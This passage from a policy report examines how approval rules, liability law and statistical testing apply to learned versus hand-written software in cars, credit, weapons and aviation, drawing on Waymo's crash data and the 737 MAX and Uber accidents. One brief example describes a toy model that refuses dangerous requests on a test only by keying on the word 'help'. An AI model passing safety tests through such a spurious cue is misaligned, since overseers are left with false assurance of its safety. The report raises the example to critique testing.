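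The regulation specifies how much warning the vehicle needs when another road user moves into its lane. A car that closes on an obstacle at speed *v* and brakes at a constant rate *b* needs a distance of *v*²/2*b* to stop, which corresponds to a time to collision of *v*/2*b*. The regulation allows another 0.1 seconds for the system to start braking. The brakes then take 0.3 seconds to reach full force, which adds about 0.15 seconds. At 60 km/h, or 16.7 m/s, with braking at 6 m/s², the total is 1.39 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 1.64 seconds. If the time to collision is longer than this when the other road user enters the lane, and they were visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand, the vehicle must avoid hitting them. These figures come from the physics of braking and an assumed reaction time, so they apply equally to a neural network and a short set of written rules.

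The rest is largely a set of management rules. The manufacturer must run a safety management system covering development, testing, suppliers and faults that appear in use. An authority must audit this system and renew its certificate at least every three years. The manufacturer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and must defend them with evidence. The authority assesses the safety argument through spot checks and tests on a track and real roads.

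The regulation mentions algorithms only in its documentation requirements. Manufacturers must identify the design methods and tools behind their software, and explain how data is processed "if continuous learning algorithms are implemented". This is much more permissive than TR 5469's limit on learning in operation. But UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), adopted by the UN's vehicle regulation forum, recommends that AI software updates should not significantly change certified functions without renewed certification.

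One of the regulation's neutral requirements is still easier to check in symbolic software. If a threat to human life is unavoidable, the vehicle must not weigh people's lives by their personal characteristics. An inspector can search written rules for any line that uses age or sex. A network that turns images into steering commands could have a preference based on these characteristics without anyone intending it, and an inspector would have to infer it from many staged emergencies.

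The UN forum adopted its own rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026. The requirements are identical under two international agreements, and officials expect them to take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle approved in one participating country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, China and Canada belong only to the 1998 agreement, which does not include this mutual recognition. Countries can also add to the common text. In UNECE's *ADS* (2026), China's representative described a national regulation based on the UN draft but with more detailed provisions.

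Under the UN rules, manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk, submit a safety case, run an audited safety management system, record safety data and monitor vehicles after sale. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, says the system must be at least as safe as a competent human driver and that the rules do not prescribe particular technologies. *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, by the transport organisation ERTICO, calls the rules "outcome-focused", which describes their goal better than how they are enforced. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. In this report's terms, the UN rules are mainly management rules with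 an outcome as their target.

Artificial intelligence came up during the drafting. In December 2025 CLEPA and OICA, the associations of parts suppliers and car makers, submitted *ADS* (2025) to clarify a "statement on use of artificial intelligence". Delegates had already argued about method for years. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a Russian expert maintained that AI is a design feature of a product, so the forum should write no design requirements for it. By contrast, UNECE's *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) records that the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, preferred narrow AI and supervised learning, and defended this as a conservative position.

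The argument has reopened since the vote. In October 2026 Japan proposed examining whether end-to-end driving, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to decisions, needs its own requirements. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of its paper, Japan acknowledges that such systems respond flexibly and depend less on detailed maps, but is concerned that investigators may be unable to see how a system reached a decision, reproduce its behaviour or find the cause of a crash. The same month, the Netherlands proposed a neutral alternative, in which manufacturers would run an AI management system covering data, development, testing and updates. A requirement to make crashes reproducible would address Japan's concern about investigations without naming end-to-end AI, and would also apply to any other software whose failures nobody can reconstruct.

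Britain's approach is the most general. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must issue a Statement of Safety Principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It consulted on a draft in 2026. ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) summarises the principles, which include obeying traffic rules, anticipating hazards, adapting to weather, behaving predictably and protecting vulnerable road users. All of these concern how the vehicle drives rather than the algorithm it uses. ITS UK, an association for the transport technology industry, supports the draft but wants clear definitions, objective measures and practical requirements for evidence. Without them, two assessors could both accept that a car must behave predictably and still disagree about whether a particular car does, which is the usual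 problem with neutral wording.

A more basic objection is that this kind of approval leaves too much to discover on the road. Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, finds that Regulation 2022/1426 deals with opaque software by limiting where vehicles may drive, judging the behaviour of the whole system instead of its components, and continuing to test after sale. Eriksson concludes that this makes the public subjects of a "continuously extended laboratory", because the approval process never resolves the uncertainty.

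The description is fair, since manufacturers are expected under the regulation to find and fix safety gaps in vehicles already on the road with other people. Banning learned software would not end the experiment, because part of the opacity Eriksson describes comes from a vehicle's interactions with an open environment. A car with readable rules would also meet people whose behaviour its programmers had not foreseen. Starting with smaller areas, lower speeds and fewer vehicles would expose fewer people, whatever software the cars used.

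### Whether liability law favours learned software

Approval rules apply before a vehicle goes on sale. After an accident, a court may apply product liability law, which makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products. European liability law does not mention programming methods either, but Lerch argues that it could still reward manufacturers for choosing one over another.

A product is defective when it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts make this more concrete with a risk-utility test, under which a manufacturer must take a safety measure if its cost is reasonable compared with the harm it would prevent. Lerch distinguishes such a defect from incorrect software, which does not match its specification. An error unrelated to safety is not a defect, and software that matches its specification can still be defective if the specification has a gap, such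 as SMIRK's omission of people lying in the road.

When the specification is sound and the error does affect safety, an engineer who finds the error in hand-written code can usually fix it cheaply, and the fix may save a life. The manufacturer therefore fails the risk-utility test. Lerch doubts that the test should count the cost of finding the error, even if the manufacturer argues that this would have been extremely high. European law deals with undiscoverable defects through a separate and stricter defence, which applies only if the state of science and technology did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Lerch expects courts to hold that a programming error is always discoverable. In effect, the law would require hand-written safety code to be correct.

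A court cannot look for a proof of correctness in a learned system, so it can ask only whether the developers tested the system enough. Since nobody can test every traffic situation, Lerch argues that how much testing is necessary should be decided by weighing costs against benefits. A manufacturer that tested its network properly might therefore avoid liability for a failure, even though it would have been liable if the same mistake had been in a written rule. Lerch calls this an "escape" to approximation and warns that it could lead to a race to the bottom in quality.

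Lerch builds on a dispute between American scholars. Marchant and Lindor argued in 2012 that manufacturers of autonomous cars would be liable for almost any flaw, because an improvement that could have saved a life would nearly always have been worth its cost. Geistfeld replied that this assumes programmers write the car's behaviour as explicit rules. Geistfeld thinks courts can examine the code of rules that constrain the learned part, such as an instruction to stop at every stop sign, but should judge the learned part by whether it was tested adequately before sale. Lerch accepts this distinction and points out that it gives manufacturers an incentive to write fewer rules, because a court then has less code to find incorrect. The incentive remains in neuro-symbolic systems, which combine written rules with machine learning. Lerch would require the written rules to be correct, but the system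 as a whole would still be judged by testing.

The incentive is probably weaker than the word "escape" suggests. Lerch accepts approximation only where a correct solution would be too expensive or too hard to compute. Calculating time to collision from radar readings takes one division, so a manufacturer that trained a network to do it badly could not use test results as a defence. Nobody has a correct set of rules for recognising a pedestrian in a camera image, so there are none to escape from. The incentive is strongest for tasks that people could describe in rules only with considerable effort, such as deciding when to merge into traffic. Lerch's argument is a legal one, and it includes no evidence that any manufacturer has chosen machine learning for this reason.

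The law has also changed since Lerch wrote. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, then still a proposal, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets a court presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the injured person shows that a defect is likely. An injured person will find it easier to claim such difficulty when a product uses a neural network than when it follows a few readable rules, so learned systems could lose some of the advantage that Lerch describes.

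Lerch makes an exception for behaviour that the law guarantees. Germany's Road Traffic Act, for example, requires an autonomous vehicle to put itself into a state of minimal risk if it could continue only by breaking traffic rules. Lerch argues that training a network on examples of stopping safely would not be enough, and proposes a rule of thumb: "Features that are mandated by law to exist shall be explicitly coded". On this reading, a law that requires an outcome also determines the method, even if it doesn't mention software.

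Lerch considers the objection that mechanical brakes sometimes fail and nobody expects them to work every time. Lerch answers that the risk-utility test requires correct code for a guaranteed behaviour because such code is usually affordable. This argument holds for the instruction to stop, but not for recognising when to stop. To recognise that continuing would break a traffic rule, a car may depend on a learned system to detect a sign or a barrier. If that system fails, readable rules do not help, as in Cleaveland and colleagues' simulation.

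The exception could also eliminate the freedom to choose a method. Regulation 2022/1426 contains dozens of requirements that begin "the ADS shall" (ADS means automated driving system), including a general duty to detect and respond to pedestrians. If each were a guarantee in Lerch's sense, manufacturers would have to write rules for most of driving. Lerch avoids this by letting courts decide whether a provision requires a guaranteed behaviour or only great care. That seems sensible, but a manufacturer may not learn which one applies until after an accident.

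### Neutral duties that are harder for learned systems to meet

Other neutral rules are harder for learned systems to meet. The draft AI Act required high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output. Lerch thought this might leave explicit rules as the only option for some systems, but noted that an accompanying recital seemed to accept good documentation and instructions. What a duty to explain involves therefore depends on whether the law requires an account of the system in general or of one particular decision.

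Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must state the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender cannot just say that the applicant's score was too low. A lender using a traditional scorecard can look up which answers lost the applicant the most points. But if it uses a neural network that combines hundreds of variables, it needs another technique to estimate which of them mattered, and must be confident that the estimate is accurate.

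The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers Regulation B, told lenders in 2022 that an algorithm's complexity does not excuse them from giving specific and accurate reasons. The Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025 as part of a broad retreat from regulating through guidance, but the duty to give reasons comes from the Act itself. Lenders may use learned models, even ones that people cannot read, as long as they can identify the real reasons for a model's decisions. A lender that cannot do this for a neural network must choose another model, even if the network predicts defaults better.

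In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called on governments to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The proposal does not name machine learning, but a weapon that selects targets with a neural network would have difficulty meeting this requirement, and one that continued to learn after deployment would have even more.

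A symbolic weapon could also fail the ICRC's test. A landmine follows a rule that anyone can read, to explode under enough weight, but the person who lays it cannot know whether a soldier or a child will step on it. The test covers how a weapon is used as well as how it is designed, so it can catch a danger that a ban on learned targeting would miss. A learned system might be predictable enough to pass if it were restricted to a narrow class of military objects, in a place without civilians and for a short time.

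At the start of December 2026, no treaty in force contained the ICRC's proposed prohibition. The UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC jointly urged governments in 2023 to conclude a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. A group of government experts has been working on possible elements of an agreement under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, with a mandate to report to that treaty's review conference in November 2026. A government that adopted the prohibition would still have to decide how much unpredictability to allow and what evidence a weapon's developer must produce.

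## Whether testing can show that a system is safe enough

Inspectors can check a list of braking scenarios on a test track. A limit such as one death per ten million hours of driving is much harder to check, and this difficulty is the basis of a serious argument against relying on outcome rules alone:

- An outcome rule works only if the developer can show the required result before the system harms anyone.
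- Testing cannot show that a failure rate is very low.
- Safety rules must therefore also look at how the developer built the system.

### How much testing without a failure is enough

Suppose a car has a constant probability *r* of causing a death in any given mile. Its chance of completing *n* miles without a death is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is almost exactly *e*<sup>−*rn*</sup> when *r* is small. A clean test never proves that *r* is zero, because a dangerous car can be lucky, but testers can drive so far that such luck becomes improbable. To claim with confidence *C* that the rate is below *r*, they must drive until a car with exactly that rate would have only a 1 − *C* chance of a clean record. Setting *e*<sup>−*rn*</sup> equal to 1 − *C* and solving for *n* gives:

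*n* = −ln(1 − *C*)/*r*

At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is 2.996, so the car must cover about three times the average distance between failures without having one.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) uses the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as its benchmark for driverless cars. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. A single death during the test raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. If the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference takes about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years for the same fleet. The benchmark also changes over time, and was 1.73 in 1994.

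Aviation requires far more testing. The usual requirement for a critical aircraft system is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the same formula, demonstrating this takes 2.996 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years for one machine. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that the requirement is reasonable, because even when it is met, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with a 30-year life has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

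Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that is allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. They also tried a reliability growth model, which extrapolates from the fall in a program's failure rate as developers fix its bugs. They fitted the model to measurements from one program and estimated that developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

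They found one exception. If a program makes a single decision a day and testers can run each decision in a tenth of a second, they can complete the test in about 1.3 years. A flight control computer makes ten or more decisions a second, so testing it this way would save little time. Simulation on many computers could supply more hours of testing, but the quality of the evidence would depend on the simulator, and Prebet and colleagues' simulator did not match its own specification.

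Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a test with no failures. If the observer starts with no view about the failure rate and the system runs for *t* hours without failing, its chance of running another *s* hours without failing is *t*/(*t* + *s*). The system therefore has an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has, so an observer who wants even odds of a billion more hours without failure must first see a billion.

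These calculations apply equally to symbolic and learned software, because they treat the system as a black box. They also assume that the test conditions represent real use, which makes the results optimistic.

### What driverless fleets have shown so far

The largest body of evidence comes from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, whose cars use machine learning extensively. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes on surface streets with police-reported crashes of human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas, giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and it counts every crash in which another vehicle or person touches its car, whoever was at fault.

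| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles (95% interval) | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 (0.58–0.78) | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 (0.23–0.37) | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 (0.002–0.03) | 0.21 | 95% |

The intervals come from applying the exact Poisson method, which Waymo also uses, to the crash counts its figures imply (about 183, 80 and 3). They reflect only chance variation in Waymo's own crashes, not errors in the human rate, which could matter because people often fail to report crashes. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported and raises the human injury rate accordingly. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be about 74% lower.

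Waymo did this analysis itself, although it uses federally required crash reports and publishes the data. A peer-reviewed study by its researchers used similar methods at 56.7 million miles and found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. In July 2026, TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reported that an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also favored Waymo. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

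The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, so it is a low standard. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles therefore added a second comparison group, drivers of recent cars, many of which have automatic safety features. As *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars. That rules out newer vehicles as the main explanation. Nobody has yet made a similar comparison with sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

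Testing has therefore shown what many people doubted it could show about injuries on city streets, but it has not done so for deaths. Waymo says it has too few miles to detect a significant difference in fatal crashes. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the formula requires 275 million miles even if nobody dies, and the fleet has driven slightly fewer. The true requirement could be higher or lower, since the national rate includes freeways and rural roads, where Waymo has driven little or not at all.

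The serious-injury figure includes deaths, but by itself it would support a conclusion about deaths only if driverless cars had roughly the same ratio of deaths to serious injuries as human drivers. Software could crash rarely but do unusually severe harm when it does, for example by failing to brake at all. In Waymo's simulations of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are useful evidence about familiar kinds of fatal crash, but simulating past crashes cannot reveal new kinds that human drivers do not cause.

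### Whether the evidence has to come first

Most of those miles carried paying passengers, so the evidence came from cars already in use. One premise of the argument against outcome rules is that such evidence comes too late. Whether it does depends on how much harm a failure causes and what the system replaces. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet must drive 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that its injury rate is below the human one. Cars as dangerous as human drivers would injure about three people over that distance, the same number that human drivers would have injured. A regulator can reasonably accept this risk for a small fleet and stop the fleet if its record is bad. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies of this kind, along with rules that regulators revise as evidence arrives. A regulator could not take the same approach to a new reactor protection system, because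 the first failure might be a catastrophe.

Showing that a system is unsafe can also take much less testing than showing that it is safe. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. The system passed 6 of 14 tests of basic driving competence and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver. An outcome-based rule would have kept it off the road without anyone looking at its code.

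### Why a good record goes out of date

Companies change their software constantly, and miles driven on an old version may not count as evidence for the new one. Littlewood and Strigini note that most reliability models assume a repair works, but a bad repair can introduce a new fault of any severity. The only direct way to rule this out is to run the new version for a long time. On the strictest view, every update therefore resets the count of failure-free miles to zero.

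Waymo pools the miles driven by all its software versions, because dividing them would leave too few for each. In 2026 Waymo was driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that rate, it would have to leave its software unchanged for about 69 weeks to collect 275 million miles on one version. Pooling is reasonable if the company checks each release well enough to be confident that it is no worse than the last. But that confidence comes from the release process, which an outcome rule would not cover. Even for cars, a claim about the software on the road today depends partly on how the company develops it.

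New places raise a similar problem. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a program's reliability varies considerably from one user to another and that nobody knows how to convert a figure between environments. In July 2026 Waymo was preparing to drive without a human in Denver, but it acknowledges that none of its five established cities gets much snow. Its record in those cities is a much better guide to Denver in summer than in January. Other differences between cities can be harder to anticipate. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as an exception to the Insurance Institute's result, although Waymo's own data give an 84% reduction in injury crashes there.

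When a fleet starts driving in a new city, there is very little evidence of how safe it is there. Over 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, Waymo had no crashes causing serious injury or death, while human drivers would have had about 1.9. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would also have had none about 15% of the time, by chance.

Freeways are an example of this limit. Waymo's published comparison leaves them out because the company has driven few freeway miles. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that in November 2026, after repeated incidents in construction zones, California regulators called the cars an "imminent hazard" on freeways, and Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide. Waymo had evidence from hundreds of millions of miles on city streets, but traffic moves more slowly there.

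### Whether development methods provide the missing evidence

If testing cannot establish a very low failure rate, it seems natural to look at how developers built the system. Standards such as IEC 61508 do this by grading techniques for each safety integrity level (SIL). The main objection is that very little evidence connects these techniques to the failure rates they are supposed to deliver.

Littlewood and Strigini calculate how much a development method's record can show about its next product. Suppose the method has succeeded in all *n* past projects, meaning that each product met its reliability target. An observer with no other information should expect the next project to succeed with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, this is 11/12, which leaves a one-in-twelve chance that the next product misses its target. Reducing that chance to one in a thousand would take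 998 successes in a row. Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that the new project resembles the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that a development method alone can support "only modest claims".

It is also unclear how anyone would count the successes. To know that a past product fails less than once in a billion hours, someone must have observed it for billions of hours. A widely used product can eventually accumulate those hours, because thousands of copies run at once. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, until a large outage in January 1990. But such evidence takes years of service to collect, and it does not show which of the developers' techniques made the product reliable.

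Experiments on design methods have the same limitation. Butler and Finelli discuss a technique in which separate teams each write a version of a program and the system takes a majority vote. If the versions failed independently, three fairly reliable programs would make an extremely reliable system. Knight and Leveson tested this by running 27 versions on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini add that using different versions does improve reliability, but by much less than independent failures would. Researchers could learn this only because the programs failed often enough to study. Butler and Finelli conclude that no experiment can establish that a design method produces software with a failure rate as low as aviation requires.

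*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from measurements of the development process, because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". It also notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4, while recognising that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate that way. IEC 61508 therefore combines two kinds of evidence, neither of which reaches the required level. Strigini (2025) observes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that even expensive analyses supporting claims of very rare accidents are "so often wrong", and that human wickedness is not the reason.

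Good development practice is still useful. A code review that finds a wrong braking threshold makes the car safer, even if no one can calculate by how much. The problem comes when a regulator treats a completed list of techniques as proof of a failure rate. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, gives a practical reason to avoid this: developers can measure software reliability in some cases, and those who merely follow a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk that measurement would have revealed.

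### Combining both kinds of evidence

Bayesian methods can combine test results with evidence from a system's design and development. An assessor uses the design and development evidence to state a degree of belief before the test, then updates it with the results. If the initial belief is confident enough, the conclusion can depend entirely on it. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a system that should have an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, but that the developer will test for only a thousand. The assessor can conclude that it meets this target only by more or less believing so before the test.

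Conservative Bayesian methods limit the danger by requiring the assessor to state only part of a belief. Suppose the evidence from development justifies 90% confidence that a car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. The assessor need not say how the remaining 10% is distributed, because the method uses the least favourable beliefs consistent with that one statement. In this case, those beliefs give a 90% probability to a rate of exactly a tenth of the human rate and 10% to a rate just above the human rate, where a bad car is hardest to distinguish from a good one.

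Let *θ* be the initial confidence, *ε* the low rate and *r* the human rate. After *n* miles without a death, the odds that the car is at least as safe as a human driver are at least:

*θ*/(1 − *θ*) × *e*<sup>(*r* − *ε*)*n*</sup>

Starting with 90% confidence means odds of 9 to 1, and reaching 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. At the rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the fleet must drive about 76 million miles without a death, compared with 275 million from the simple formula. If the development evidence justified only 50% confidence, the fleet would need about 300 million. Good evidence about development can therefore greatly reduce the driving needed, provided that the initial 90% confidence is justified.

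In aviation, prior confidence does not reduce the testing required nearly enough. Even with 90% prior confidence that the failure rate is at most a tenth of the limit, a system allowed one failure per billion hours would still need about 95,000 years of failure-free operation. Someone who was already 95% confident would need no test to reach the goal, but would then have no independent check on that opinion. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) addresses this remaining doubt about whether the argument for a system's dependability is sound.

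### From more evidence to a required method

The argument justifies looking beyond test results. When the permitted failure rate is far lower than any feasible test can reach, or when software and conditions change faster than miles accumulate, a regulator has good reason to ask for design analysis, records of how the developer checks updates, and monitoring in service. A management rule can require all of these. Braband and Schäbe apply similar reasoning to learned systems. They estimate that a claim based on past use alone would need 300 million failure-free hours at SIL 4, which they consider hard to achieve in practice. They conclude that assessors must analyse the trained model itself, not that developers should avoid training one.

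The limits of testing do not by themselves justify a rule about how systems are built, because a neural network and a hand-written program with the same permitted failure rate need the same number of failure-free test hours. Supporters of such a rule would also have to show that one kind of software allows much stronger evidence than another for the task in question, and that developers of the excluded kind could not supply equally good evidence in some other way.

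Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) offer such a premise in *Beyond Benchmarks*. They argue that tests predict future safety only when a causal theory connects the two. Physics explains why a car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h should also protect them at lower speeds. There is no comparable theory for a neural network, because it may have learned an accidental pattern. In their example, a talking toy refuses every dangerous request on a test only because each one contains the word "help". It might then tell a child how to build a bomb if the child asks without using that word.

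This is a weakness of small, hand-picked tests, but it separates learned from symbolic software less sharply than Stanovsky and colleagues suggest. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar complaint about conventional programs in 1993. A bridge that holds ten tonnes will hold nine, but digital systems do not change their behaviour smoothly, so a program that handles one input correctly may fail on the next. A large random sample of real use can also support a prediction without any causal theory, as long as future use resembles the sample. Waymo's record supports conclusions in this way about injuries on the streets where it already drives. Stanovsky and colleagues themselves propose human oversight for high-risk uses, which would restrict what a learned system may do without requiring developers to replace it with written rules.

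## Whether readable rules make a system safer

Symbolic software offers a kind of evidence that test driving cannot, because an inspector can read the rules and look for dangerous ones before anyone uses the system. Some researchers conclude that regulators should keep opaque models out of high-stakes decisions. Their argument runs as follows:

- People can inspect symbolic systems.
- Inspection finds dangerous faults.
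- For high-stakes tasks, developers can build a symbolic or otherwise interpretable system that performs as well as an opaque one.
- Regulators should therefore bar opaque models from those tasks.

The best-known version comes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. She considers two mandates. Under the stronger, for certain high-stakes decisions, "no black box should be deployed" if an interpretable model exists "with the same level of performance". Under the weaker, organisations that introduce black boxes "would be mandated to report the accuracy of interpretable modeling methods".

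The stronger mandate is a method rule that applies only where a readable model performs as well as the black box, so any extra safety must come from readers noticing faults that the performance figures don't show. The weaker mandate is closer to a management rule, since developers must try a readable model and publish the result but can still choose the black box.

### Whether a readable model performs as well

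Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial product that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. Rudin compares it with three rules that the CORELS algorithm learned from records in Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) reports an average accuracy of 66.5% for CORELS and 66.0% for COMPAS across ten test sets. The difference is much smaller than the variation between test sets.

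CORELS keeps its lists short by minimising the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty, *λ*, for each rule. The comparison used *λ* = 0.005, so the algorithm added a rule only if the rule cut the error rate by at least half a percentage point. Shorter models also give people fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. If people mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99<sup>130</sup>).

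The readable model in this comparison is the learned one, so the comparison does not favour symbolic software over machine learning. Rudin explains that experts designed COMPAS by hand and that it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. A ban on machine learning would therefore have removed the three readable rules and kept the secret questionnaire. Both models are wrong about a third of the time, so readability does not make either good enough to decide who goes to jail.

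Rudin's other examples support the same conclusion. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Readable models helped the team correct errors in the data, which improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition, readable models did as well as black boxes. Rudin suggests that such results are common because many different models usually fit a limited dataset about equally well, and a large group of good models is likely to include a simple one.

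Later studies support this for many tasks, but not all. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested an explainable boosting machine, which adds up separate contributions that people can plot and examine. It scored 0.8430, while four leading opaque models scored between 0.8430 and 0.8440. The researchers had decided in advance to treat differences below 0.005 as unimportant. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), the readable model did worse, with an AUC of 0.900 against 0.917. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so the readable model ranked about 20% more pairs in the wrong order.

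*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews earlier work. In one comparison it covers, opaque models had only a limited advantage in accuracy on 16 pharmaceutical tasks. Another study it covers, on public policy decisions, found interpretable models no easier to explain than black boxes. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets and found that those designed to produce the simplest models took significantly longer to train.

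A regulator enforcing the stronger mandate would have to decide how close counts as "the same level". With a margin of 0.005, the black box with an AUC of 0.917 would be legal, but with a margin of 0.02 it would not. The regulator would also have to decide who must look for the readable alternative and how hard. The reporting mandate leaves much less for the regulator to decide, because buyers and inspectors can judge the gap for themselves.

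These comparisons all use tables whose columns already have a meaning, such as age or number of earlier arrests, whereas a braking system that detects pedestrians starts with pixels. For images, Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of its training pictures. It might classify a bird as a sparrow, for example, because its head and throat resemble a sparrow's. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they derive from. An inspector can see which comparisons led to a decision, but cannot tell from them whether the network would recognise a person lying in the road.

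The readable approach becomes more competitive once perception software has located the surrounding traffic. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) compared a rule-based planner, which chooses a car's path by written rules, with a learned one on a simulated driving benchmark. Each had 25 at-fault collisions, while a system that used both planners and verified their proposed paths had 16. On a second benchmark of unusual and highly interactive situations, the combined system scored 22.8% higher than the better planner alone. A regulator that applied the stronger mandate and considered only collisions would ban the learned planner, because the readable one had no more collisions, and would thereby rule out the combined system, which had fewer than either.

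### Three accidents involving explicit logic

Some evidence supports the claim that inspection finds dangerous faults. Rudin describes a network for reading X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" printed on some images, which indicated the type of machine, not the condition of the patient's lungs. A rule that mentioned this word would have looked wrong to any doctor. But accidents also happen when the logic is explicit. They can be caused by errors in the specification or the code, or by false information in a rule's input.

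The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high. MCAS contained no machine learning. Two 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. In their 2019 final report on the first crash, Indonesian investigators found that a repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor, so it read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS used only that sensor, although the aircraft had two, and it could activate again after the pilots corrected it. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds.

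The code followed its specification, but the specification allowed one false reading from the miscalibrated sensor to endanger the aircraft. Anyone who read the logic could see that it relied on one sensor. To recognise how dangerous this was, a reader also needed information that was not in the code: how often such sensors fail and what pilots do when several alarms sound at once. The explicit logic did make the repair easier to define. The revised software compares both sensors, activates only once for each event and cannot overpower the pilots.

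The Uber self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had a more complicated mixture of faults. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, found that the software tracked her until the crash but kept changing its label for her and never correctly predicted her path. According to *Blind Spot*, the software reset its tracking each time the label changed, so it failed to recognise that she was moving into the car's way. Smart Cities Dive reports that the NTSB also found the software was not programmed to react to people crossing outside a crosswalk.

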